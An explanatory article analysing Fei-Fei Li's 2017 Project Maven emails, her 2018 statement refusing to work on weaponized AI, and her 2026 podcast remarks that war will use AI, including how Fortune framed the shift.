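# Fei-Fei Li on AI in war: her 2018 statement and her 2026 remarks

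## Who Fei-Fei Li is and why her view on military AI matters

Fei-Fei Li is a Chinese-born American computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers used to train computers to recognise objects. She is a professor at Stanford University, was chief AI scientist of Google's cloud computing business in 2017 and 2018, and became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD in November 2026. In 2018, when Google was supplying the Pentagon with software to analyse drone footage, she told *The New York Times* that working on a project to weaponize AI was against her principles. In late 2026 she told the biographer Walter Isaacson on his podcast that war has always used the tools people build and will use AI. *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026) described the later remarks as a shift.

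Gioino also wrote that few people have more standing to comment on the subject. That is fair as far as the technology goes, because Li helped create the conditions for modern image recognition and held a senior post at Google while the company worked for the Pentagon. But her training is in physics and engineering, and any forecast she makes about how states will behave in war needs the same evidence as anyone else's.

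### From Chengdu to AMD

Li grew up in Chengdu, in south-western China, and emigrated to New Jersey at 15, around 1992. Her parents had less than $20 between them and spoke no English, as she recalled in Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* (2023), an interview about her memoir. She worked in restaurants and in the family's dry-cleaning shop while at school. Princeton then offered her a full scholarship, and she was so surprised that she asked two school advisers to check the letter.

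She graduated in physics in 1999 and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering in 2005 at the California Institute of Technology, where she turned to computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. After a year at the University of Illinois, she taught at Princeton, where she began ImageNet in 2007. She moved to Stanford in 2009 and directed its AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. According to her official profile, Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud from January 2017 to September 2018, during a sabbatical. In that period, Google took on the drone work and announced that it would not renew it.

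Back at Stanford, Li co-founded the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), a research and policy centre, in 2019. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a startup that builds "world models". These systems learn how objects move in three-dimensional space from data such as video, whereas a chatbot learns mainly from text, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. The expected uses are robots and self-driving cars. AMD bought World Labs in 2026, and Li took her present post as part of the sale.

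### ImageNet and the drone footage

Modern image-recognition software learns to recognize an object, such as a teapot, from examples rather than from a written description. Programmers give it many pictures labeled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The method needs many examples, and in the early 2000s researchers had few. Caltech 101, an earlier collection that Li also worked on, covered 101 categories and commonly offered 15 to 30 training pictures for each.

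ImageNet was far larger, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which Li co-authored. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They collected candidate pictures from search engines and paid online workers, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to confirm what each picture showed.

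The team also used the collection to test programs that label images, in a yearly contest that began in 2010 and covered a subset of 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition became the standard version of the dataset, which *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes as having 1.2 million labelled images for training, 50,000 for checking progress and 100,000 for the final test. Entrants received the test images without labels, ran their programs on them and sent the output to a server for scoring. Because the organisers kept the correct labels secret, nobody could tune a program to the answers, and a program that had merely memorised its training pictures would do badly. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and the picture counted as an error if none was right.

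The best entry had an error rate of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 16.4 per cent, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. The Toronto group used a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations, with 60 million adjustable numbers, and trained it on graphics processors. Most rival entries still relied on image features that engineers had designed by hand. A year later, the large majority of entrants had switched to deep networks, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7 per cent.

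Li provided the data that made it possible to train a network like the one that won, and the public test that showed how much better it was. She did not invent the network itself. Other researchers have constantly drawn on her contribution. The original ImageNet paper had over 76,000 citations by November 2024, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

From 2013 the contest included a harder task, object detection, in which the program must draw a box around every instance of each target category. Researchers score it on recall, the share of real objects that the program finds, and precision, the share of its reported objects that are really there. If footage shows 100 trucks and the program marks 80 objects, of which 60 are trucks, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. In a war, poor recall means that an enemy vehicle passes unseen,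 and poor precision can contribute to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

The Pentagon set up Project Maven to gain this ability by applying AI to drone footage. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He ordered "computer vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts" for video from drones in the campaign against the Islamic State group. The military had more footage than its analysts could watch. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Allen (2017) wrote that teams working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's output. Much of the job was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

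Much like the ImageNet team, Maven's staff relied on images labelled by hand. Holiday photos are poor training data for recognising trucks from above, so people labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the project hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, told a technology summit in 2017 that the immediate aim was to detect 38 classes of object. He credited researchers at Stanford and three other universities with the "stunning" state of computer vision. The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017. IBTimes UK put the early software's accuracy at 80 per cent, a figure that doesn't separate missed objects from false alarms.

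### What counts as weaponized AI

People who argue about such software often use terms with different meanings interchangeably. Weaponized AI is AI that someone builds or adapts to help cause harm in conflict. For example, on some small attack drones in Ukraine, a human pilot picks the target, and image-recognition software steers the drone onto it if jamming cuts the radio link.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A common example, older than ImageNet, is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source.

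A decision-support system finds, sorts or ranks information, including possible targets, for a human who makes the decision. Maven was this kind of system in 2017. Its software marked objects in video, and an analyst worked out what they meant.

People disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as weaponized AI, and both sides can quote the same talk by Cukor. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. He also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Allen thought the stakes were relatively low while the software only counted cars, but he pointed out that drone footage can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and so whether soldiers may attack them.

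Li's 2018 statement was about projects to weaponize AI, and it rules out Maven only if "weaponize" is read broadly. On a narrow reading, only software that itself aims or fires is weaponized. This leaves out software that shapes an analyst's report, even though the report may be the reason for a strike. A broad reading includes everything that informs the decision to attack. It fits Maven's purpose better, since Work asked in his memo for "actionable intelligence" in an armed campaign, but it could also include maps and weather forecasts.

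### Predicting a practice, approving of it and joining it

Li's statements also differ in kind. "Armies will use AI" is a prediction, which events can show to be wrong. "It is acceptable to use AI to defend peace" is a moral judgement, which events cannot settle in the same way because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is permissible. "I will not work on weaponized AI" is a personal commitment that covers only the speaker's own actions, and readers can check it against what the speaker goes on to do.

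A doctor who looks after professional cyclists may expect some riders to keep doping as long as races carry prize money. She can consistently believe this while thinking doping is wrong and refusing to supply the drugs. If she remarks that there will always be doping, her friends have no reason to suspect that she has begun to prescribe the drugs. They would have a reason if she started to argue that a little doping is fair, since that would be a new moral judgement. If she wrote a prescription, she would have broken her commitment not to supply the drugs, whatever she said about doping.

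A prediction can still weaken a commitment, depending on why the person made the commitment. If the doctor refused in the hope that refusals like hers would end doping, she loses that reason once she expects doping to continue, but not if she refused because she wants no part in it. Li spoke in 2018 of her principles, which sounds more like an unwillingness to take part than a plan to keep AI out of war.

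Li's 2018 sentence was a commitment, and the 2026 remark that made the headline was a prediction. The two are compatible, so they don't show that she changed her view. Evidence of a change would have to come from a moral judgement that she had earlier rejected, or from work of a kind that she had ruled out.

### Timeline, September 2017 to December 2026

- **September 2017:** Google takes on work for Project Maven as a subcontractor. Li, at Google Cloud, discusses with colleagues by email how to announce it.
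- **December 2017:** Maven's first algorithms reach military analysts.
- **6 March 2018:** Fortune (2018) reports on Google's part in Maven. A company spokesperson says that the military will use the technology only to recognise images, on unclassified data.
- **May 2018:** *The New York Times* publishes extracts from the emails, with Li's statement about her principles.
- **June 2018:** Google tells employees that it will not renew the contract, and issues its AI Principles, which include a pledge against weapons.
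- **September 2018:** Li's sabbatical at Google ends and she returns to Stanford.
- **2019:** Li co-founds Stanford HAI.
- **2024:** Li co-founds World Labs. In December she addresses the United Nations Security Council on AI.
- **February 2025:** Google removes the weapons pledge from its AI Principles.
- **April 2026:** A group of Google employees urges the chief executive to refuse classified military AI work.
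- **28 September 2026:** World Labs (2026) announces its agreement to join AMD.
- **14 October 2026:** Isaacson's podcast launches, with Li among the guests listed in Podnews' *Walter Isaacson’s New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026).
- **16 November 2026:** AMD completes the purchase, and Li becomes its chief scientist.
- **29 November 2026:** *Fortune* publishes Li's remarks on AI in war.
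- **1 December 2026:** Release date of the full podcast episode.

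## What Li said to Walter Isaacson

Walter Isaacson is a history professor at Tulane University who once edited *Time* and ran CNN. He has written biographies of Benjamin Franklin, Albert Einstein, Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, and on his podcast, *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, he interviews people who are building AI. The media company Kaleidoscope makes the podcast and iHeartPodcasts distributes it. Kaleidoscope's press release, which Podnews carried, listed Musk, Peter Thiel and the Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei as guests alongside Li. It also listed two men whose companies sell to armies: Alex Karp of Palantir, which makes software for analysing intelligence, and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes drones and autonomous weapons.

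Kaleidoscope announced the series as "Debuting today" on 14 October 2026, but The News International's *Elon Musk to share key message on solving US national debt* (2026) gave 20 October as the date of the first episode, so the company had probably released only a trailer on the 14th. New episodes were to follow weekly. Li's episode came out on Tuesday 1 December. *Fortune* had an exclusive early clip, and Gioino reported on it two days before the release.

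### The recording date

Isaacson and his producers do not appear to have published the recording date, which matters because Li recently changed jobs. On 28 September the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD stock, and on 16 November Li became an AMD executive. If she spoke to Isaacson after that, she might have wanted to avoid offending either AMD's military customers or engineers who dislike military work.

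Kaleidoscope wrote in a press release on 14 October that the series "includes conversations with" Li and the other guests. Taken literally, this means that Li had already recorded her conversation seven weeks before its release, but publicists also announce guests who have agreed to appear and have not yet recorded.

Isaacson's introduction of Li also helps date their conversation. In TMTPost's *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the episode, he gives her position at Stanford and does not mention AMD. The omission would be strange after 16 November. It is weaker evidence that they spoke before 28 September, because other people kept using Li's old titles after the announcement. On 21 October, for example, the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence* still described her as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs.

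That Hoover page accompanied an interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin, which Li recorded before AMD announced the purchase, according to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). So at least three weeks passed between the recording and the broadcast. In October, ifeng's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) ran her interview for the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, under a headline that presented her as AMD's Fei-Fei Li speaking out for the first time, although the article explained that the conversation took place before the deal. Readers of *Fortune* could also assume that Li was already at AMD when she spoke, because the summary of Gioino's article calls her AMD's new chief scientist. That was accurate on the day of publication but may not have been on the day she spoke.

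AMD could have influenced Li's answer even if it was recorded in early September. Companies usually negotiate a purchase of this size for weeks or months before they announce it, and the startup's chief executive normally takes part. Li also had a commercial interest whoever owned World Labs, since armies might want its software for robots and vehicles. Commercial interests could therefore have shaped her answer on any plausible date, but there is no evidence that they did.

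### Isaacson's question

Isaacson had worries of his own, which he described in November while discussing the series on the economics podcast *EconTalk*. According to the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), he said AI's builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, and he feared that they were putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave humans out of the loop.

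Isaacson also raised weapons at the start of Li's episode. In TMTPost's transcript, he tells listeners that the technology Li helped to advance now unlocks phones and guides self-driving cars, and is also used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He asks who controls what these machines see and do, and how the next wave of AI can add to people's control over their own lives rather than take it away.

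Isaacson raised the subject of war by pointing to Ukraine and Iran, where drones and autonomous weapons have become more common. He mentioned Luckey, who wants technology companies to work with the military. Then he asked Li whether she thought the danger was military use of the technology or technologists who withdraw from "serving national security purposes".

This question is harder to answer well than it looks, because the two dangers don't exclude each other. Someone can fear both that armies will use autonomous weapons carelessly and that careful engineers who stay away will leave the work to careless ones, while someone else might think neither danger is great. A guest has to play down one danger to pick the other, and she will look evasive if she picks neither, even if she has a clear view.

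Isaacson also asked about danger. That question did not cover whether it is right to build such weapons or whether Li would help build them, so she could answer it fully without mentioning her own work.

### The prediction

Li's most quoted remark is that it is "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that the tools people build will stay out of military practice. To support this, she listed things people have used in war and peace, "from stones, rocks, to knives, to fire, to gunpowder, to airplane". She then predicted, "I believe it will be using AI."

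The list is a claim about the past, which is for historians to judge. The last sentence is a very safe prediction, because it would be wrong only if armies gave up software they already use. Maven's algorithms had reached military analysts almost nine years before she spoke, and Isaacson had just told his listeners that image recognition was used in autonomous weapons.

Her remark is also much broader than the question. Isaacson had asked about drones and autonomous weapons, and Li's answer was about "any tools we build". Her remark would be true even if armies used AI only to schedule lorry repairs or translate captured documents. Li may also believe that most armies will soon let machines select and attack people without a human decision, but nothing in the quoted passage implies this, and she does not call autonomous weapons unavoidable there.

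The word "pragmatic" goes slightly beyond prediction. Calling a belief unpragmatic means that people who act on it will plan badly, while calling it unrealistic means only that it is false. On this reading, Li was advising her listeners not to rely on keeping AI out of armies altogether. That advice suits people who want to sell AI to the Pentagon, but it equally suits campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because rules are needed only if armies might use the technology.

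This remark is in some tension with what Li said elsewhere in the episode. When Isaacson asked about jobs, Li stressed, according to TMTPost's summary, that technology is not destiny and that human-centred AI should strengthen people's control over their lives. If people can decide how AI affects employment, it is fair to ask why they can't decide whether it is used in war. The most likely explanation is that Li thinks people can choose how they use a technology, but not whether anyone will put it to military use. Her next remarks, which were about control, fit this reading.

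### The refusal to take a side

Li did not choose between Isaacson's two dangers. She called the matter "a very, very thorny issue" and "a very, very nuanced topic", and she didn't think there was "a singular answer". In a subheading above the exchange, Gioino wrote that Li "won't take a side".

Li's answer about war looks more like a habit of mind than a line prepared to dodge a question that might lose her customers, because she answers other questions the same way. Earlier in the episode, Isaacson asked whether the United States was turning from a country of risk-takers into one obsessed with rules. She replied that technology is a double-edged sword, that some regulation is there to protect people, and that the right balance is too complicated to sum up in a few words. She also warned against labelling AI as either pure utopia or the end of the world. She used the double-edged sword comparison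 again when the subject was war.

Li's refusal is still informative. She did not agree with Luckey that withdrawing is the danger, or say that military use is, though a firm opponent of military AI would have found that an easy choice. This leaves her somewhere in the middle, which covers a wide range of views. An engineer in the middle might build a missile-defence system but refuse to build an attack drone, or might build neither but not blame colleagues who do.

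### Defending peace and controlling the technology

Li then told Isaacson that people sometimes need AI "to defend peace", and that sometimes "we need to control it so we don't actually hurt people unnecessarily".

The first half is a mild moral judgement rather than another prediction. By saying that "we need" AI to defend peace, Li implied that this use is at least sometimes justified. If she had earlier held that AI should never serve a military purpose, this is the one quoted remark that could show a change of view. If she had objected only to building weapons with it, there is less conflict, because a country can defend itself with AI in ways that few people would call weaponizing, such as using image recognition to spot troops gathering at its border.

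Nearly everyone can accept the phrase "defend peace", which makes it a weak guide. Software that helps a city shoot down incoming drones clearly fits. People who order a strike on the factory that makes the drones believe that the strike fits too, and governments that invade their neighbours commonly claim to be defending something. Li gave no test for telling these cases apart.

The second half is also a moral judgement, and the important word is "unnecessarily", which a pacifist would have left out. It suggests that Li accepts some harm as necessary and objects to the excess. The laws of war make a similar distinction. They forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but not all attacks that harm civilians. Li may not have weighed the word so carefully in conversation, and one adverb is too little evidence for a theory of her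 ethics. But the word fits the rest of her answer, in which she treats war as something to limit.

Li did not say who should exercise control, and her "we" is broad enough to include armies, parliaments and companies. An army could require an officer to approve every strike, a parliament could ban some weapons, and a chipmaker such as AMD could refuse certain customers.

She ended by hoping that people will mostly use AI "to create a vibrant economy", and called the whole mixture "the messy reality". She also described human history as one of war and peace, science and technology, and storytelling and art, all at once. These remarks show that she did not regard war as the main use of AI or as a welcome one, though she was not making a forecast or proposing a rule.

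### Her own work

In the quoted answer, Li made predictions and moral judgements but no personal commitment. She did not say that she would now work on military AI, and she did not repeat her 2018 promise to stay away from projects that weaponize AI. Her answer is consistent with either position.

Isaacson could have narrowed this down by asking whether Li would take on a contract like Maven today, or whether she would object if AMD sold chips for an autonomous weapon. Her answer would have been much better evidence of a change than her views on gunpowder. The published extracts are only a few sentences from a long conversation, so her silence on these points does not show a deliberate choice.

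### How *Fortune* framed the remarks

Most readers probably encountered Li's words through *Fortune*, and parts of the article make different claims. The headline contrasts what Li "once said" with what "now she says". Both halves are close to the record, but the first broadens her 2018 statement. Li said then that it was against her principles "to work on any project" that she thought would weaponize AI. In the headline, "weaponizing AI" itself went against her principles. This turns a promise about her own work into a judgment of everyone's, which makes her calm forecast that war will use AI look like a retreat.

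The least accurate part is the photo caption, which reads that Li "once was against AI in defense, but said it's now inevitable". Opposing weaponized AI is different from opposing AI in defence, which includes logistics, medicine and the analysis of footage. Gioino's own article reports that Li backed the Maven deal, a defence contract, in her emails. The word "now" is also misleading because it suggests that military AI recently became unavoidable. Li argued that people have always taken their tools to war, so it was never avoidable. "Inevitable" is a fair summary of her tone, but she did not use the word in the quoted remarks.

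The article's online summary contains a smaller change. In it, Li says that war has always used "the latest tools". Li said that people have used tools in war, and listed some. The claim that armies reliably adopt the latest tools is stronger and more doubtful, since a single important invention that they declined to use would count against it.

The body of the article is more careful. Gioino correctly describes the 2018 statement as a refusal to work on anything Li believed would weaponize AI, and quotes enough of the exchange with Isaacson to show that Li declined to take a side. Gioino nevertheless writes that the comments "mark a shift". This is reasonable as a description of emphasis, since Li spoke in 2018 about what she would not do and in 2026 about what armies will do. But the article's quotations are not enough to show that her beliefs changed, because she could have held every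 one of the 2026 views in 2018.

### Reactions

The remarks seem to have attracted little public comment in their first week. News outlets do not appear to have reported a response from any named person by 5 December, including Luckey, other AI researchers and the Google employees who had protested against Maven.

In China, TMTPost published its transcript that day and introduced it with five main points from the conversation, on robots, ImageNet, the limits of language models, human responsibility for AI, and Li's habit of choosing a worthwhile goal before worrying about the obstacles. None was about war. The headline was about why language models alone will never produce a real robot.

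## The leaked emails of 2017 and Li's statement of 2018

Whether Li had changed her mind by 2026 depends on what she thought earlier, and there is little evidence of that. It consists mainly of some paragraphs she emailed to colleagues in September 2017, when Google was about to join Project Maven, and two sentences she gave to *The New York Times* in May 2018, when the work had become a scandal. Journalists tend to quote them side by side, although she wrote the emails privately to help with the announcement of a contract and made the statement publicly after reporters had asked her about the emails.

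### The email thread

Google's sales staff had no press plan for Maven. Scott Frohman, the company's head of defence and intelligence sales, asked colleagues for advice on publicity. The email thread included Li, members of the communications team and Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government.

"It's so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN!" Li wrote, in a passage that the news site Gizmodo obtained and SiliconANGLE (2018) reprinted. She called it "a great win" and wanted "a good PR" about the Defense Department's work with Google Cloud Platform, which rents out Google's computers and software. She advised that the announcement take "a vanilla cloud technology angle" and talk about things like storage, networks and security, and she told her colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

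She gave several reasons. Google was already "battling with privacy issues" over AI and data. Weaponized AI was "probably one of the most sensitized topics of AI", and the story would be "red meat to the media". She reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war. She did not know what would happen if journalists took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons".

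Li also wrote that Google Cloud had spent 2017 building a theme of "Democratizing AI", and that she and Diane Greene, its chief executive, had been talking about "Humanistic AI", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). She said she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images".

The *Times* reported that Black questioned this plan, pointing out that Google had won an award specifically for AI. An announcement about storage and networks would have left out the main thing the Pentagon was buying, and anyone who obtained the contract could have shown this. Black expected someone to obtain it, because members of the public can request government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. She wrote that the news "will eventually get out" and asked whether it would be best to release it "on our terms".

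In another email that month, which The Intercept (2019) quoted, Black wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar", so she was not arguing for openness in general. She and Li both wanted Google to control the story, but they disagreed about whether it could do so without mentioning the AI.

Google initially had considerable control over publicity. It was working through another company, ECS Federal, and Black told her colleagues that the terms ruled out press releases without mutual consent. The Defense Department would not mention Google without the company's approval. Google announced nothing, and the public learned of its role from journalists in March 2018. Its silence made the story Li had feared easier to write, because reporters could truthfully call the work secret.

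### Extracts and dates

The *Times*, Gizmodo and The Intercept each obtained emails and published different parts of them. Overlapping phrases in the excerpts suggest that most of Li's quoted words come from one message, but no outlet appears to have published it in full.

The extract published by the *Times* and repeated by Business Insider makes Li sound alarmed, but the longer passage in Gizmodo shows that she was also delighted. In the *Times* version, "Avoid at ALL COSTS" opens a sentence, and the next sentence is about weaponized AI. In Gizmodo's version, the same words follow a "but" halfway through a sentence that begins by proposing publicity for the deal, and the next sentence is about privacy. Either someone cut a few lines without marking the gap, or Li used the phrase twice.

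WinBuzzer (2018) wrongly attributed a line about the deal's value to Li, which makes her look like the one concerned with the money. The Intercept's fuller text shows that Black wrote it.

Other accounts are imprecise about the date or subject of Li's email. Pressman (2018), writing in *Controversial Google Military AI Contract Fuels AI Regulation Debate* on the day the *Times* published its report, called the email "recent", though it was eight months old. He also used her sentence about the media to introduce the possible misuses of AI, though she was describing what journalists might write. Gioino made a similar mistake in 2026 when she wrote that Li had "warned colleagues about weaponized AI". In the published extracts, Li warned them against letting the public connect Google with it.

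When Li wrote to Frohman, the public did not know about Google's role and employees had not protested. By the time she gave her statement eight months later, thousands of them had signed a petition against the contract and about a dozen had resigned. Her statement is good evidence of the position she was willing to take in May 2018, but weaker evidence of what she had thought while Google was competing for the work.

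The record also has large gaps. Black referred to a memo of 13 September that was not among the leaked emails, and she wrote "We will call tomorrow", so colleagues discussed at least some of this by phone. When The Intercept asked the Pentagon for its documents on Google's part in Maven, officials found 5,000 pages and refused to release any, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information". The law defines that category largely through physical hazards such as explosives and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages needed to be withheld.

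The leaked emails show that Li knew Maven involved AI, supported the deal and foresaw that people would connect it with weapons. Google declined to discuss the emails, and Li did not dispute them in her published statement. But the extracts don't prove that she never raised a moral objection, because she could have done so in a meeting, on the phone or in an unleaked message.

### What Google agreed to build

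An internal Google timeline, which The Intercept also obtained, gave the initial focus as "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Tracking means following the same object, such as a truck, from one frame of video to the next, so that an analyst can see where it goes.

Tracking is the part closest to the use of force. Software that only detects and classifies objects can show that 12 trucks are parked in a village, but software that also tracks them can help an analyst follow one truck from a suspected weapons store to a house, which soldiers may then watch or attack. The timeline does not appear to define "limited", and the Pentagon has not published the 38 classes of object it wanted to detect or the rate of false alarms.

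On 27 October 2017, a Google Cloud team went to Beale Air Force Base in California, a major hub for drone pilots, to visit some of the Air Force analysts who would use the software. The analysts were to be the main testers from June 2018, so Google's tool was still months from testing when Maven's first algorithms reached the military in December 2017.

The company's engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond that first task, according to the timeline. In emails that Gizmodo obtained and Quartz summarised, managers described a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool that would cover a whole city. A user could click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds in almost real time. Such a tool would be much more ambitious than counting trucks, and harder to present as routine image labelling.

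None of the published extracts connects Li with the city tool, and the visit to Beale came a month after her email. These documents are better evidence of where Google hoped the work would lead than of what she thought she was supporting in September. She may have known about all of it or only about the narrower task.

### The competing sums

Greene told employees in 2018 that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to SiliconANGLE, the company also insisted that it was mostly providing open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used anyway.

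Black had given higher figures in September 2017, putting the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would run until March 2019, which is consistent with an 18-month term starting in September 2017.

Google does not seem to have publicly explained the difference. Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year, so Greene may have been giving a rough annual figure, or she may have been counting only part of the work. Either way, employees who heard "$9 million" would have underestimated the contract's value.

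The largest figure, $250 million a year, is the least certain. "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year," Black wrote. The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected that much in annual revenue. But "spend" describes what a customer pays, so Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. If Google had received the same share of that budget as in the first deal, between 50 and 60 per cent, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year, still more than 12 times the annual income from the first contract.

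Maven could also lead to bigger contracts for Google. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the security certification of Google's cloud, which she called "priceless", and that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Intercept thought she meant JEDI, a cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google Cloud was well behind Amazon and Microsoft, and Amazon had also competed for Maven.

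This helps explain Li's excitement. As a senior executive at a business in third place, she had good reason to celebrate a contract that could lead to more Pentagon business, whatever she thought about drones. It also explains why she proposed a story about cloud computing, since Google hoped to sell storage and security to the rest of the Defense Department.

### The statement of 2018

Li's published statement to the *Times* was two sentences long. She said, "I believe in human-centered AI to benefit people in positive and benevolent ways." She added that it was "deeply against my principles to work on any project that I think is to ...".

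Business Insider wrote that Li had "doubled down on her email". That is a strange description, because in the published parts of the email she wrote about how the public would react to weaponized AI and didn't mention any principle. Her statement was about what she herself would do.

The first sentence expresses a general hope that few people would disagree with. "Benevolent" describes the intention behind an action, so a general who buys software to protect soldiers from ambush could use the word sincerely.

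Li had already used this language in December 2017, three months into Google's Maven contract, when she told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that she had been advocating human-centred AI. Bremmer had brought up Robert Oppenheimer's conflicted feelings about the atomic bomb and asked whether AI should advance as fast as possible. In the transcript in GZERO Media's *Ok, Google* (2017), Li replied that no technology should be "pushed as fast as possible without thinking and without care". She also asked him, "were we ready for nuclear technology?"

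That exchange makes it harder to dismiss the 2018 statement as pure damage control, since Li had talked about careful development before the scandal. But she didn't mention Maven to Bremmer, although he interviewed her at Google's headquarters and had just raised the subject of scientists and weapons. The contract's publicity terms may have prevented her. Because she left it out, his listeners couldn't compare what she told him with the military work her division was doing.

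The second sentence of the statement is more specific. It commits only Li, not Google or anyone else, and its wording limits that commitment further.

The phrase "to work on" clearly applies to an engineer who trains the software, but less clearly to an executive who takes part in other ways. Li wrote in 2017 that "we're close to getting" Maven, which suggests that she saw the contract as a shared achievement, and she advised on how to present it. Many people would call that working on the project, but others would reserve the phrase for those who built the product. The published emails do not show that Li did any of the technical work.

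The phrase "any project" makes the commitment broad in one respect, since Li made no exception for a just war or a democratic government. If she thought a project was meant to weaponize AI, her principles ruled it out, even if its purpose was to defend a country under attack. This part of the statement is the hardest to reconcile with her remark to Isaacson that people sometimes need AI to defend peace.

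But the word "project" also narrows the statement. ImageNet was not a project to weaponize AI, even though military contractors later benefited from methods that researchers developed with it. The phrase "is to weaponize" has the same effect because it describes a project's purpose, not what others might later do with the results.

The most important qualifier is "that I think", which makes Li the judge of which projects count. To show that she had broken her commitment, someone would have to show that she worked on a project she believed was meant to weaponize AI, not just one that most people, or most experts, would call weaponization.

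The words "I think" may be a loophole. Li was still an executive at a company under attack in the press, which had good reason to choose its words carefully. But people also say "I think" out of habit, and any promise based on conscience depends on the judgement of the person who makes it. A doctor who refuses to take part in procedures she considers harmful has made a real commitment, even if her colleagues disagree about which procedures are harmful.

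With the qualifier, outsiders can't use the statement to predict what Li will accept, because she did not say where she draws the line. In the two sentences, she did not mention Maven, explain whether she considered it a project to weaponize AI, or express regret about the emails. She also used the present tense, so the statement does not strictly establish that she held the same principle in September 2017, although people usually call something a principle only if they have believed it for a while.

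### Why she wanted AI left out

Li wrote that she was worried about Google's reputation. It is harder to tell whether she was worried about anything else.

Critics can fairly object that she seemed more concerned about publicity than about ethics. She recognised that people would associate the contract with weaponized AI, and she proposed changing the announcement. In the published extracts, she did not suggest asking the Pentagon how it would use the software, adding limits to the contract or turning it down.

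Frohman had asked about publicity, which partly answers this criticism. People asked about a press release usually reply about the press release, and nobody should expect a full account of their ethics. This explains why Li did not discuss the morality of drone strikes, but it does not excuse her advice, which would have misled people even if Maven was harmless. Customers and employees who read about storage and networks could not have objected to military AI, because they would not have known that Google was supplying it.

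Alternatively, Li may have had moral doubts and expressed them as a concern about the press. Executives sometimes do this because a warning about bad headlines can persuade colleagues who would ignore an ethical one. Her capital letters and the phrase "deeply against my principles" suggest that she felt strongly about the subject. But if she had hoped to steer her colleagues away from the contract, she is unlikely to have called it "so exciting" or proposed celebrating it. Any doubts she had were probably about where such work might lead, not about the contract itself.

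It is also possible that Li did not consider Maven a weapon. She could then support the contract and fear that journalists would misdescribe it without contradicting her refusal to weaponize AI. Her phrase about the media "picking up a theme" fits this reading, because people often use such words for a story they consider unfair.

Her employer was certainly making this argument by the spring of 2018. According to Data Center Knowledge, Greene described the work as scanning drone footage for things like landmines and called it "Saving lives kind of things". Google maintained that the software did not identify targets or make decisions about attacks. A computer-vision researcher could find this convincing, since the program drew boxes around objects and an analyst did the rest.

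There was public evidence against it, though. Allen described Maven as the Defense Department's first attempt to use this kind of AI in a combat theatre. The US Air Force's Air University carried an official account of plans to deliver the algorithms to "warfighting systems". The Intercept (2019) described the software as helping analysts to "identify unique targets", which is close to what Google denied. SiliconANGLE exaggerated in the other direction by reporting that the Pentagon had said it would soon be "winning wars with computer algorithms". In the Department of Defense article, that phrase described a topic officials had discussed at a conference.

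Li's own words also make this reading harder to accept. She worried about reports of "AI weapons" and of "AI technologies to enable weapons". The second phrase reasonably describes software that helps analysts find targets. She therefore knew in 2017 that weaponized AI could have this broader meaning and that people might apply it to Maven, though she may have rejected that description herself.

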